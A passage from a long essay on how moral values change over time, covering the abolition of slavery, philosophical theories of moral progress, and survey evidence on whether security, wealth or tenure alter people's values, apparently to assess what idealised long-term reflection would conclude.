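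People have changed their minds about slavery more completely than about almost anything else. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. According to the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*, he found the work disagreeable but had no moral scruples about it. He left the sea in 1754, became a clergyman ten years later, and published his attack on the slave trade in 1788. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says he came to look back on the trade with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously, by which time he had spent decades in a safe job that consisted largely of thinking about right and wrong.

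### What changed people's minds about slavery?

The British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and grew faster than anyone could have predicted (HistPhil, *New Works in the Field*, 2023). Local groups across the country sent petitions to Parliament, and people of different classes and churches stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but persistent activists and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

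The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument alone would not have ended slavery, because the people with the power to end it were biased. In a 2018 podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet. He believed that slavery violated the slaves' rights, but feared that freeing them at once would ruin the economy and their owners, so he proposed a gradual process that would have kept most of them enslaved for decades. He also believed that the law violated women's rights, but wanted equality for them immediately. He could have defended the difference by saying that emancipation would disrupt the economy more than votes for women, but he seems to have given a lot of weight to the owners' losses and very little to decades of unpaid labour.

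Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. She thinks moral rules have to be ones that everyone living under them could accept. If so, a powerful person who works out the rules alone has to guess what other people would accept, and is likely to guess in his own favour. The escapes were evidence that slaveholders had guessed wrong about what their slaves would accept.

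Anderson calls this kind of action contention, which includes all the ways people complain about rules, demand changes and make it hard for others to carry on as usual. Contention shows powerful people what others will accept and puts them under pressure to take it into account. Idealised conditions could preserve the information, since a fully informed slaveholder would know exactly what his slaves thought of him. But they would remove the pressure that people put on each other.

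Anderson thinks practical pressure was essential to ending racial segregation in the American South. She says its defenders were happy to talk forever as long as nothing changed. They gave way when boycotts and blocked streets disrupted ordinary life, and when northern companies began to worry that their southern department stores were making them look bad. The companies may have learned something about justice, but they were also protecting their sales.

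In "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices", Anderson examines the arguments white American abolitionists used, which appealed to the Golden Rule and to people's equality before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but disputed how they applied. Asking slaveholders to imagine changing places with a slave didn't work either. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionist side, because many abolitionists shared the slaveholders' premises about race, authority and the Bible. Someone who held those premises could have made his opinions fit together and ended up with a more orderly defence of slavery.

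This is a serious problem for anyone who expects reflection alone to correct such views, but Anderson's conclusion is broader than her argument, which is mainly about people with a stake in slavery. Most of the British who signed petitions owned no slaves, and their campaign succeeded by outvoting the slaveholders rather than convincing them. Pamphlets and sermons may have been enough to persuade these petitioners. Mass protest is also an uncertain guide to what is right, since many white Southerners refused to accept abolition. Anderson can answer that their refusal came from the bias of privilege, but then we need to identify that bias before we know whose protest to trust.

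If she is right even about people with a stake, Christiano's plan to let everyone think in peace is incomplete. Suppose someone had guaranteed all property in 1780 so that people could reflect without fear of losing it. The slaveholders would have kept their slaves while they reflected, and the slaves would have lost their main means of making the slaveholders listen. Somebody has to decide who owns what before the reflection begins, and in 1780 that was the moral question at issue.

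Anderson also doubts that thinking, however careful, can replace trying things out. People often regret big decisions that they made carefully and with all the information they could get. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the years after emancipation as a series of experiments. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to find out how free labour would work, and freed people, by fighting over its terms, helped to settle what others understood freedom to mean. If this is how people usually improve their moral ideas, ten thousand years of discussion might achieve less than a few generations of living under different rules. A long reflection could include such experiments, but a computer predicting its outcome would then have to predict their results as well.

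### Would abolition have happened anyway?

People had criticised slavery long before an organised British campaign began in the 1780s. The Open University lists the French jurist Jean Bodin in the 1570s and the Portuguese priest António Vieira in the 1650s among the earlier critics. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the campaign's timing mainly to the American Revolution and its aftermath. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) explains the connection. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery and liberty. After losing the American colonies, the British had a reason to show that their empire deserved respect, and people could gain moral prestige by opposing the slave trade.

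On this account, many people already felt that slavery was wrong, but a contest between nations made opposing it a cause worth joining. The social rewards pushed people towards a view that almost everyone now thinks is right. Without the contest, they might have gone on disliking slavery and doing nothing about it.

In "What We Owe the Future" (2022), William MacAskill uses Brown's research to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. According to the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Brown's main reason for thinking so is that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves sometimes rebelled, but there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have arisen independently.

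This argument works better for the time before 1780 than for the time after. Once the British campaign had succeeded, Britain pressed other countries to follow, so later campaigns could hardly be independent. The absence of earlier campaigns needs another explanation. Perhaps a campaign needed cheap printing, cities and wage labour, and these came together only once. But these conditions don't seem to have been sufficient, since the Netherlands was rich, urban and commercial, yet it abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863, without a mass movement like Britain's.

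A rare event may still be likely over a long enough period. Suppose that successful campaigns against slavery arise by chance, on average once every 3,000 years. The chance of at least one during MacAskill's imagined 10,000 years of debate is 1 − e^(−10,000/3,000), or about 96%. This is also the chance that slavery would be illegal at the end of the debate, but only if no ban is reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after a huge revolt in what is now Haiti, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. If reversals came on average once every 1,000 years, slavery would be illegal only about a quarter of the time in the long run, because each ban would last 1,000 years on average and each period without one 3,000.

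These rates are invented, but they show why the timing of a moral change matters less than whether people later reverse it. If people who have given up slavery rarely want it back, they will probably end up opposing it whatever the order of events. If they can lose the conviction as easily as they gained it, there may be no settled view to predict. It is hard to tell from history which is true, because later governments had economic and diplomatic reasons not to bring slavery back, whatever people believed about it.

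### The argument from moral truth

Abolition is one of many changes roughly in the direction of liberal values, which Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defines as recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval authorities executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages, and courts used torture to investigate crimes. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer argues that the best explanation for all these changes is that people are discovering moral truths.

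Huemer argues against an evolutionary explanation of this change. If liberal values had always helped people to have more surviving children, they should have spread long ago, and if they have only recently begun to help, the change is still much too fast. American racists, for example, didn't start having fewer children than other people when the segregation laws ended in the 1960s. Culture can change this quickly, but Huemer thinks "our culture changed" only restates what needs explaining. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage moved the same way for centuries in nearly every part of the world, and he doesn't believe a random process would produce this.

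Huemer suggests that some people in every society are slightly better than others at noticing its moral errors. Even these people rarely move far from what everyone around them believes, because it's hard to do. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to have influential jobs. The next generation then starts with better moral views and can notice a few more errors.

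If Huemer is right, ideal reflection should continue the trend toward liberal values and perhaps speed it up, since people would have more time to notice errors and fewer reasons to defend them. He also thinks liberal values in particular deserve trust, because bias would lead us to favour our own children, tribe and nation, so a belief in the equality of strangers doesn't look like a product of bias.

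Huemer's account of reformers is less convincing. In the early twentieth century, many scientists, doctors and other educated reformers had the intelligence and influence he describes, yet they supported eugenics and persuaded governments to sterilise people they considered unfit. He also gives most of the credit to writers and politicians, whereas in Anderson's account slaves who ran away had a large part in changing other people's minds. A plan for reflection based on Huemer's account would give thoughtful people time, while one based on Anderson's would make sure that the people most affected could interrupt them.

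The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replies that Huemer has counted one large change as many separate ones. If each of the nine issues on Huemer's list, from war to colonial rule, had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving the same way would have been 1 in 256. But the issues weren't independent. Racism helped people justify slavery, so campaigns against one weakened the other, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigns for racial equality.

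Countries also influenced each other. Anthropologists have known of a similar problem since 1889, when Francis Galton asked how many of the societies in a comparison had copied a custom from their neighbours. Almost every country now accepts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but governments negotiated it together at the United Nations after the Second World War had horrified them all. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than many independent discoveries would be.

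Hopster has to explain the direction of the change as well as its coherence. He points out that growing wealth, trade and communication gave different societies similar problems, such as how people of different origins could cooperate, and that similar problems often have similar solutions. He also thinks people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who demands rights for himself but denies them to others has to find a relevant difference between himself and them. But he can simply decide that there is one, as slaveholders did, so the pressure to be consistent doesn't always favour equality.

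The timing of abolition seems to be Huemer's biggest problem. If people could see that slavery was unjust, he has to explain why Bodin's arguments persuaded so few of them and similar arguments persuaded so many two centuries later. Hopster draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people took the case against slavery seriously once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Huemer can accept this and say that the alternative made the truth easier to admit. Both sides then predict much the same history and explain it mostly by economic conditions.

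Someone can also believe in moral progress without believing in independent moral truths. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that societies store and improve their norms over time, and that moral realism can't account for this. A forecaster might agree with him and still expect the improvement to continue, but she needs to know whether its causes would persist in idealised conditions.

### Energy, safety and plenty

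In "Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels" (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that people's values depend largely on how their society gets its energy. Foragers live in small, mobile groups that share food, so they dislike anyone who tries to dominate, though they tolerate quite a lot of violence. Farming supports much larger populations, which Morris thinks could hold together only if most people accepted the authority of landlords, husbands and kings. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile workers and large markets, and they do better if people regard each other as equals and rarely fight. In each period, societies whose values suited their energy source tended to grow at the expense of the others.

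Morris argues that people became less egalitarian when they took up farming and more egalitarian when they industrialised, so there has been no single drift towards liberal values. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1700 would have projected the values of farmers. People with a new source of energy, or with no need to work, could have different values again. Forethought similarly argues that if human labour no longer had any economic value, employers and governments would lose one of their reasons to treat ordinary people well.

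Morris published replies from several critics in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that ancient Athens lived by farming but valued equality among its citizens. Morris can answer that Athens depended on trade more than most farming societies, and that its citizens owned slaves. But the more exceptions he allows, the less well we can predict people's values from how they get their energy.

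The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised a problem for Morris's theory that matters more for ideal reflection. People hold their values because they think them right, not because those values suit a method of producing energy. If they came to believe that this was all their values were for, it's hard to see how they could keep holding them. People with full information would know whatever is true in Morris's theory. They might drop some values as relics of farming or industry and keep others for other reasons, but we can't predict which from the theory.

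Economic explanations of abolition have had mixed success. In "Capitalism and Slavery" (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its West Indian plantations became less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in "Econocide" (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Industry may have made it easier for Britain to do without slavery. It also enriched manufacturers and workers who had no investment in plantations, but they still had to want to end slavery.

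Buchanan and Powell's explanation in *Naturalizing Moral Regression* is more encouraging for idealised conditions. They call inclusive morality, which extends moral concern to outsiders, a luxury good. They think it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. People may lose it if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. Ordinary biases and unreliable sources of information can lead people to believe this falsely.

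If this is right, safety should make people more inclusive, and full information should prevent demagogues from frightening them with imaginary threats. Huemer objects to explanations of this kind, arguing that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries while oppressing everyone else. Buchanan and Powell could reply that aristocrats lived in dangerous societies and had good reason to fear revolts and rival families. They also claim only that inclusive morality needs favourable conditions, not that everyone in such conditions will develop it. Surveys of richer and poorer countries can test the connection between security and values more directly than stories about aristocrats. But even if safety lets people care about strangers, it doesn't determine how much they will care or what kind of life they will think is good for strangers.

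### Conquest and the pressure to conform

Force has also spread moral views. After 1807, the British Navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades. Brazil enforced a ban in 1850 after British warships had entered its ports. Forethought also cites the many religious conversions that followed conquest and the adoption of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. It suggests that if Germany had won that war, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.

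This kind of pressure better explains how a view spreads than how it began. Nobody forced Britain to turn against the slave trade. But if Britain then forced or persuaded many other countries to ban it too, their laws are weak evidence of what their people would have concluded by themselves.

Wei Dai makes a similar claim about standards of reasoning. He thinks the standards of the European Enlightenment spread mostly because Europeans conquered other peoples, or because other peoples adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Japan fits this well. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders rebuilt the army, schools and industry on Western models within a few decades, but Japan became a lasting liberal democracy only after its defeat in 1945. Germany was a leader in science in the early twentieth century and still turned to Nazism.

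So competition seems to have spread methods for finding out facts more reliably than it spread liberal values. This makes sense, because a country needs accurate beliefs about artillery to win battles, but may win them without believing that people are equal. Dai may therefore be right that people's factual standards would slip without competition.

The Mormon Church's rejection of polygamy shows how people can come to believe in a change they first made under pressure. Courts were already sending polygamists to prison when Congress dissolved the church as a legal corporation in 1887 and authorised the government to seize much of its property. In 1890, the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Some leaders went on performing them quietly until the church acted more firmly against them in 1904. A few groups broke away rather than give up polygamy, and their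 descendants still practise it and teach their children that it is right.

The two branches started with the same scriptures and arguments, and each now mostly believes what its own community practises. This looks like Clare, the councillor who slowly came to believe what benefited her. It also resembles the Southern employers, because most Mormons still disapprove of polygamy long after Congress stopped threatening their church. They may have kept the view out of habit, out of a desire to be respectable, or because after living without polygamy they found good reasons to prefer life without it. We can't tell which from the history, and only the last would give us much reason to expect the view to survive ideal reflection.

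A view people adopt under pressure can still be right. Many people think polygamy harmed Mormon women, and would say Congress pushed the church towards a better view than it would have reached alone. Whether church members would have reached that view by reflecting depends partly on whether the women could have objected without losing their homes and families.

### Judging the past by its results

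In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give three reasons not to expect past moral progress to lead everyone to the right values. One is that we got our own values from the process we are judging, so we would probably approve of its results wherever it had led. For example, a Christian Roman in the year 400 could have seen the previous several centuries as steady moral progress towards Christianity.

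Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging moral change by how people changed their minds instead of by what they concluded. If a change came from reducing bias or from testing new ways of living, we have some reason to think it an improvement even before asking whether we like it, just as we trust a medical trial more when the doctors don't know who got the drug. This removes some of the circularity of judging moral change by our own values. Some remains, because people still have to agree on which procedures are good, including what counts as bias. Someone who believes that God gave husbands authority over wives won't think that denying wives a vote makes a discussion biased.

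Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people easily overlook moral regress. The examples depend on what you value. Pointing them out can be socially risky because it often means defending an unpopular view. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were killing over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Imprisonment has increased enormously. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better could also regret the fall in family size. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country might now have over a billion people. Readers will disagree about whether this was a loss, but nobody can list moral gains and losses without taking a side on such questions.

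They also worry that past improvements relied on victims who could speak for themselves. Slaves, workers and women organised, went on strike and argued their own case. People kill some 200 million chickens every day, and chickens can't do any of this. Future people might also design digital minds that never complain about serving them, and people who will never exist can't object to not existing.

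Victims sometimes get help without organising. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later William Wilberforce, who had led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found a society for preventing cruelty to animals. Children didn't have to go on strike to get laws against child labour. So reflection and sympathy can achieve something even when the victims don't fight for it. But factory farming, which made meat cheaper, grew up long after those first laws, and the animals had no way to resist it. Ideal reflection might do better, since nobody would need cheap meat, but it would still depend on people noticing a harm without being forced to.

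### One history

Historians can't rerun the eighteenth century without the American Revolution. They can compare countries, such as Britain and the Netherlands, but these countries traded and fought with each other, and their people read each other's books. Comparisons also can't show how values would change under conditions no country has had. Every society that gave up slavery had rivals, and most of its members had to work for a living. The record would look much the same whether competition was necessary for the change or delayed it by a thousand years.

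Extending a trend is risky even under ordinary conditions. By the 1780s, the Atlantic slave trade had been growing for most of three centuries and was near its peak, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted more slavery. She would have done better to listen to the Quakers, some of whom had been condemning slavery for a century. But she would have had to pick them out from all the other small groups with unusual moral opinions, and most of those opinions never became widely accepted.

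## Surveys and natural experiments: values under greater security

Buchanan and Powell expect people to care more about outsiders once they feel safe. This matters because ideal reflection would make people very safe. We can test their view with recent evidence, since many countries have become much richer since the 1980s and researchers have surveyed people's values there throughout.

### From survival to self-expression

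The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people care most about whatever they have lacked. People who grew up hungry or frightened tend to value order, a steady income and loyalty to the group, while people who have always been safe take these for granted and care more about choosing their own way of life. Inglehart thought that people form these priorities young and mostly keep them, so a country's values should change about a generation after its economy does. He and Christian Welzel called the two ends of this scale survival values and self-expression values. Welzel later wrote of emancipative values, which put individual freedom ahead of obedience to the group.

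Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have questioned about 450,000 people in 105 countries since 1981. They ask, for example, whether divorce or homosexuality can ever be justified, whether children should learn obedience, and whether keeping order matters more than giving people a say in government. Researchers combine the answers into a score. Inglehart and Welzel's score for self-expression also included how happy people were and whether they trusted others. Happiness and trust are hardly values, and if money makes people happier, a country's score could rise without anyone's values changing. Welzel's later measure of emancipative values leaves out both.

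According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, Welzel found that emancipative values had risen in almost every country he studied. They rose fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which uses national surveys from 1981 to 2008, adds that the rise continued in the next round of interviews, between 2011 and 2014.

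It is harder to show that security caused the rise. Across 49 countries, Welzel found that growing wealth predicted a later rise in emancipative values, but these values also predicted later growth in wealth. Many countries had joined the survey late, so he estimated their earlier values by extending their later trends backwards. This assumes that values had been changing at a steady rate, which is the kind of regularity a forecaster would want to test.

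### Rich countries that grew apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that countries' values became less alike as the countries got richer, whereas we might expect them to become more alike if security moves everyone in the same direction. They used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and then how widely these averages were spread.

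The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience, rising 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for whether children should learn to obey. Part of this was almost unavoidable because few people anywhere approved of homosexuality in the 1980s, so countries had little room to differ about it. Over all 40 questions, the spread grew by only about 0.004 from one round of the survey to the next, a standardised effect of 0.17. When Jackson and Medvedev measured how far each country was from the typical one, the standardised effect was 0.05.

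They also checked whether the growth came from new countries joining the survey. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. So the divergence seems real, though it has slowed.

Two of their comparisons suggest different things about security.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who say children should learn obedience | 39% | 18% |
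| Pakistanis who say so | 32% | 49% |
| Canadians' average rating of homosexuality (1 = always justifiable) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong residents' average rating | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions, but Pakistan is still fairly poor, so Inglehart and Welzel wouldn't expect it to have followed Australia. Hong Kong is a better test because its income per person doubled between 2000 and 2020 and was about the same as Canada's in both years. People in both places became more tolerant, but Canadians changed faster, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

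This could mean that Hong Kong is on the same path but further back. Its older residents grew up poor, and Inglehart expected values to lag behind wealth. If Hong Kong kept moving at the same speed, it would reach Canada's present rating in about 40 years, but it might stop well short of that. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but found no such pattern in Asia or Africa. Countries' values also became more like their neighbours'. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh, although similar wealth remained the best predictor of similar values, at 0.59.

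A forecaster who knows only that people will be rich and safe can roughly guess how tolerant they will be, though she should be less confident outside the West. Knowing people's history as well would improve her guess. This looks like path dependence at the level of countries, at least over forty years.

Competition may also explain some of the divergence. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that people in countries with growing wealth and influence may emphasise their own traditions partly to distinguish themselves from the West. If they are right, these countries have used some of their new security to compete for status, and their values might be closer if nobody cared which civilisation was ahead. National income is also only a rough measure of security. A country can double its income while many of its people still fear unemployment or their government.

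### Do adults change their minds for good?

The World Values Survey samples different people each time, so when a country's average changes, we can't tell whether people changed their minds or whether young people with different values replaced older people who died. The difference matters because ideal reflection is supposed to change the minds of existing people.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, therefore looked at Americans who had answered the same questions three times, two years apart. Suppose that Ruth rates her agreement with some opinion on a scale from 1 to 7, and says 2 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. If she has really changed her mind, our best guess for 2010 is 6. If she has a settled opinion and her answers just vary around it, our best guess is the average of the two, which is 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated which guess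 worked better with the formula

predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are overall. If changes last, the second answer contains all the useful information and φ is 1. If people always return to where they were, both earlier answers are equally useful and φ is 0.5.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the long-running American General Social Survey, using answers from 2006 to 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 they found no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about half (129) should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did.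 Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of lasting change.

This is probably a little too low. If x people really changed their minds and stuck to it, and half of the rest happened to repeat their new answer, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. But lasting change is rare even if we double all of Kiley and Vaisey's estimates, which are below 1% of people for most questions and never above 5%.

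One exception is gay rights, on which people changed their minds for good at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions too. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church, lasted better than changes in private opinions, perhaps because someone who joins a church makes friends who expect to see her there. This may help explain why the participants in Dallas, who went home to the same friends, drifted back towards their old opinions.

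Vaisey and Kiley used a different statistical method in a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analyzed each question separately in each of three groups of respondents, which gave them 536 cases. Settled opinions explained the answers better in 71% of these cases, and lasting change in 16%. They found lasting change in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, going to bars and owning a gun. None of these is really about values.

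Other researchers see more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from short studies, and that longer studies have found attitudes changing after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* may explain much of the disagreement. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but usually small. It was also less common among American college graduates than among other Americans, which counts slightly against the expectation that educated people keep revising their values because they have more practice at reasoning.

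None of this shows that people would keep their values under idealised conditions. Adults' values may be firm enough to survive a great deal of reflection, or they may be stable only because almost nothing that happens to an ordinary adult in four years gives her a reason to reconsider them. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a change that shifts everyone by the same amount, since α absorbs it, and greater security might well cause such a change.

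Age could matter too. For some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change only in people aged 30 or younger. If people normally form their values this way, an idealised version of the councillor at 20 might hold different values from an idealised version of her at 60, even with the same information. Someone would have to choose which of them to idealise, or restore some of the older one's lost openness.

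### Predicting one's own future values

People don't expect to change much. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. People of 30 expected to change less by 40 than people of 40 said they had changed since 30, and the same pattern held at other ages. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people of every age seemed to think they had just finished changing. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert that week by their favourite band from ten years earlier.

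If this is right, we shouldn't put much trust in someone who says that no amount of reflection would change her mind. But there are at least two other possible explanations for the results. One is that people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues could check this for personality but not for values. They used a study that had measured the same Americans' personalities about ten years apart, and found that these people had changed more than others expected to change. Another explanation is that people who expect to keep their values are roughly correct, which may be so if Kiley and Vaisey are right that adults rarely change their attitudes for good.

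The other explanation is that "no change" can be the best guess even for someone who expects to change. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10, and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7 in ten years. If we ask for a single number, she should say 5. Her answer will be off by 2 either way, but she isn't underestimating how much she will change. To tell whether someone is, we would have to ask how likely they think they are to change at all. This matters for ideal reflection too, because a person can sensibly expect to be persuaded of something without knowing what.

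### Winning the lottery

Rich people differ from poor people in many ways besides having money, so comparing their values doesn't show how wealth affects those values. Lotteries help because chance decides which players win and how much.

In 2006 David Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green published a survey of 342 American lottery winners. Winners of larger prizes were more hostile to the estate tax and perhaps slightly more hostile to redistribution. But the size of the prize made no clear difference to their broader views about inequality, or about whether the government should insure people against hardship. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British people before and after lottery wins, most of them small, and reported in 2014 that winners became less egalitarian and more likely to support the Conservatives.

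This may not contradict the idea that security makes people more generous towards others, because a lottery prize changes a person's interests as well as making her safer. Someone who has just won a fortune has a new reason to dislike the estate tax, so her opinion may have followed her social and financial payoff, as it did before. In the model of Ruth's and Martin's votes, winning the lottery changes s to another number, whereas idealised conditions are supposed to bring it close to zero. The small size of the effects is perhaps more interesting, since people who had received a lot of money, and no new arguments, kept most of their political views.

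Lottery winners also mostly carry on with their ordinary lives. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. Most therefore kept the same colleagues and neighbours, and had as much reason as before to care what those people thought of them.

### Researchers who can't lose their jobs

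Tenure gives successful professors at American universities lifelong job security from a known date. Before then, a researcher has a fixed number of years to impress her colleagues and loses her job if she fails. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 researchers in 15 disciplines for five years on either side of tenure. They studied publications rather than values, but a researcher's choice of problems depends at least partly on what she thinks is worth her time.

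Researchers published more as the tenure decision approached, typically peaking the year before tenure. Hardly anyone stopped publishing afterwards. Output stayed high in biology, chemistry and other laboratory fields but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Age probably doesn't explain the turning point, because it came at tenure whether people got it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, and researchers in Europe or in government laboratories had no similar turning point.

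After tenure, about two-thirds of researchers took up at least one new topic, though nearly all of them also continued an old one. Their papers more often combined earlier work in unusual ways, which Tripodi and colleagues use as a measure of novelty. But fewer of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their subfield that year.

This pattern fits more than one of the hypotheses about competition. Researchers without tenure may avoid risky questions they think are important and turn to them once they are safe, as we would expect if competition distorts people's choices. But if competition disciplines people, they may do worse work when nobody can fire them. The fall in hits doesn't settle which is right, because risky projects fail more often and citations measure what other researchers find useful. Someone who stopped following fashion would lose citations even if her reasoning improved.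 Novelty also changed gradually, with no obvious break at tenure, which makes the change harder to attribute to the new security.

Another of their results is relevant to how much competition makes people alike. Researchers published increasingly similar amounts as tenure approached, and differed least in the year before it. Afterwards they spread out again, with some more than doubling their output and others publishing less. We would expect this if a shared threat had been holding different people close to one standard. But the result concerns only how much they wrote, and their opinions may not have followed the same pattern.

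Tenure also leaves most academic rewards in place, since professors can still win or lose grants, prizes, promotions and the respect of their peers. Output stayed high in the laboratory sciences, which depend heavily on grants, so competition for grants may have kept professors productive after the threat of dismissal was gone. But laboratories also have students and junior researchers who keep producing papers, and we can't separate these explanations. Tripodi and colleagues say that their results are correlations. Universities don't award tenure at random, and everyone in the study had already succeeded in the competition for it.

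### Philosophers eleven years later

Many academic philosophers have this kind of job security and spend much of their careers examining arguments, including arguments about values. If long practice at reflection leads people to agree, we might see signs of agreement among philosophers. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020.

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, 23% of those invited. They were divided over the main theories of ethics, though they could choose more than one. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Another 32% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Moral realists outnumbered anti-realists by 62% to 26%.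 Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions, with 75% saying capital punishment is impermissible and 82% saying abortion in the first three months is permissible. But they were split on whether it is fine to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, with 48% saying it is and 45% saying it isn't.

The organisers measured how opinion had changed by comparing similar departments in the two years and, separately, by looking at people who answered both times.

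| | Similar departments, 2009 and 2020 | Same people, 2009 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4%, 59.9% | 54.9%, 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7%, 25.8% | 30.6%, 27.6% |
| Deontology | 25.9%, 22.5% | 22.8%, 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6%, 21.3% | 29.4%, 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2%, 18.2% | 16.0%, 18.7% |
| Divert the trolley to save five | 68.2%, 66.2% | 74.8%, 67.4% |
| Don't divert it | 7.6%, 11.9% | 6.2%, 10.7% |

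These figures count only people who chose a single answer. The combined share for the three ethical theories fell in the departments, partly because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to give more complicated answers. Otherwise the figures changed little. After eleven years of articles, conferences and seminars, philosophers were no closer to agreeing on a theory of ethics. The totals could hide some changes of mind, since ten people who gave up realism would cancel out ten who adopted it, but such offsetting changes wouldn't be a sign of convergence either.

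The people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 questionnaires shifted most on the trolley question, but they may not have changed their minds. Only the 2020 questionnaire also asked about pushing a man in front of the trolley, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that philosophers judge diverting the trolley more harshly when they consider this case first. In 2020, among those who chose a side, the share who would divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which question came first. If half of them saw the pushing question first, that share would fall by about 6 points overall, almost exactly as much as it fell among the people who answered twice.

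This lack of movement seems to be reasonable evidence against quick convergence, but much weaker evidence about what philosophers would think after ten thousand years. Philosophers may also be the wrong people to look at, because they tend to work on unsettled questions. When they agree on a question, as they have about slavery, it stops appearing in surveys. In 2020, 70% of them said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, so most wouldn't take their own divisions as proof that somebody had reasoned badly.

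PhilPapers ran a second survey in 2009, in which 727 people, most of them philosophers, tried to predict the results of the first. Their predictions were quite inaccurate on the whole, even though they knew the arguments and many of the people, and only had to predict what philosophers already thought.

### Secure people still have rivals

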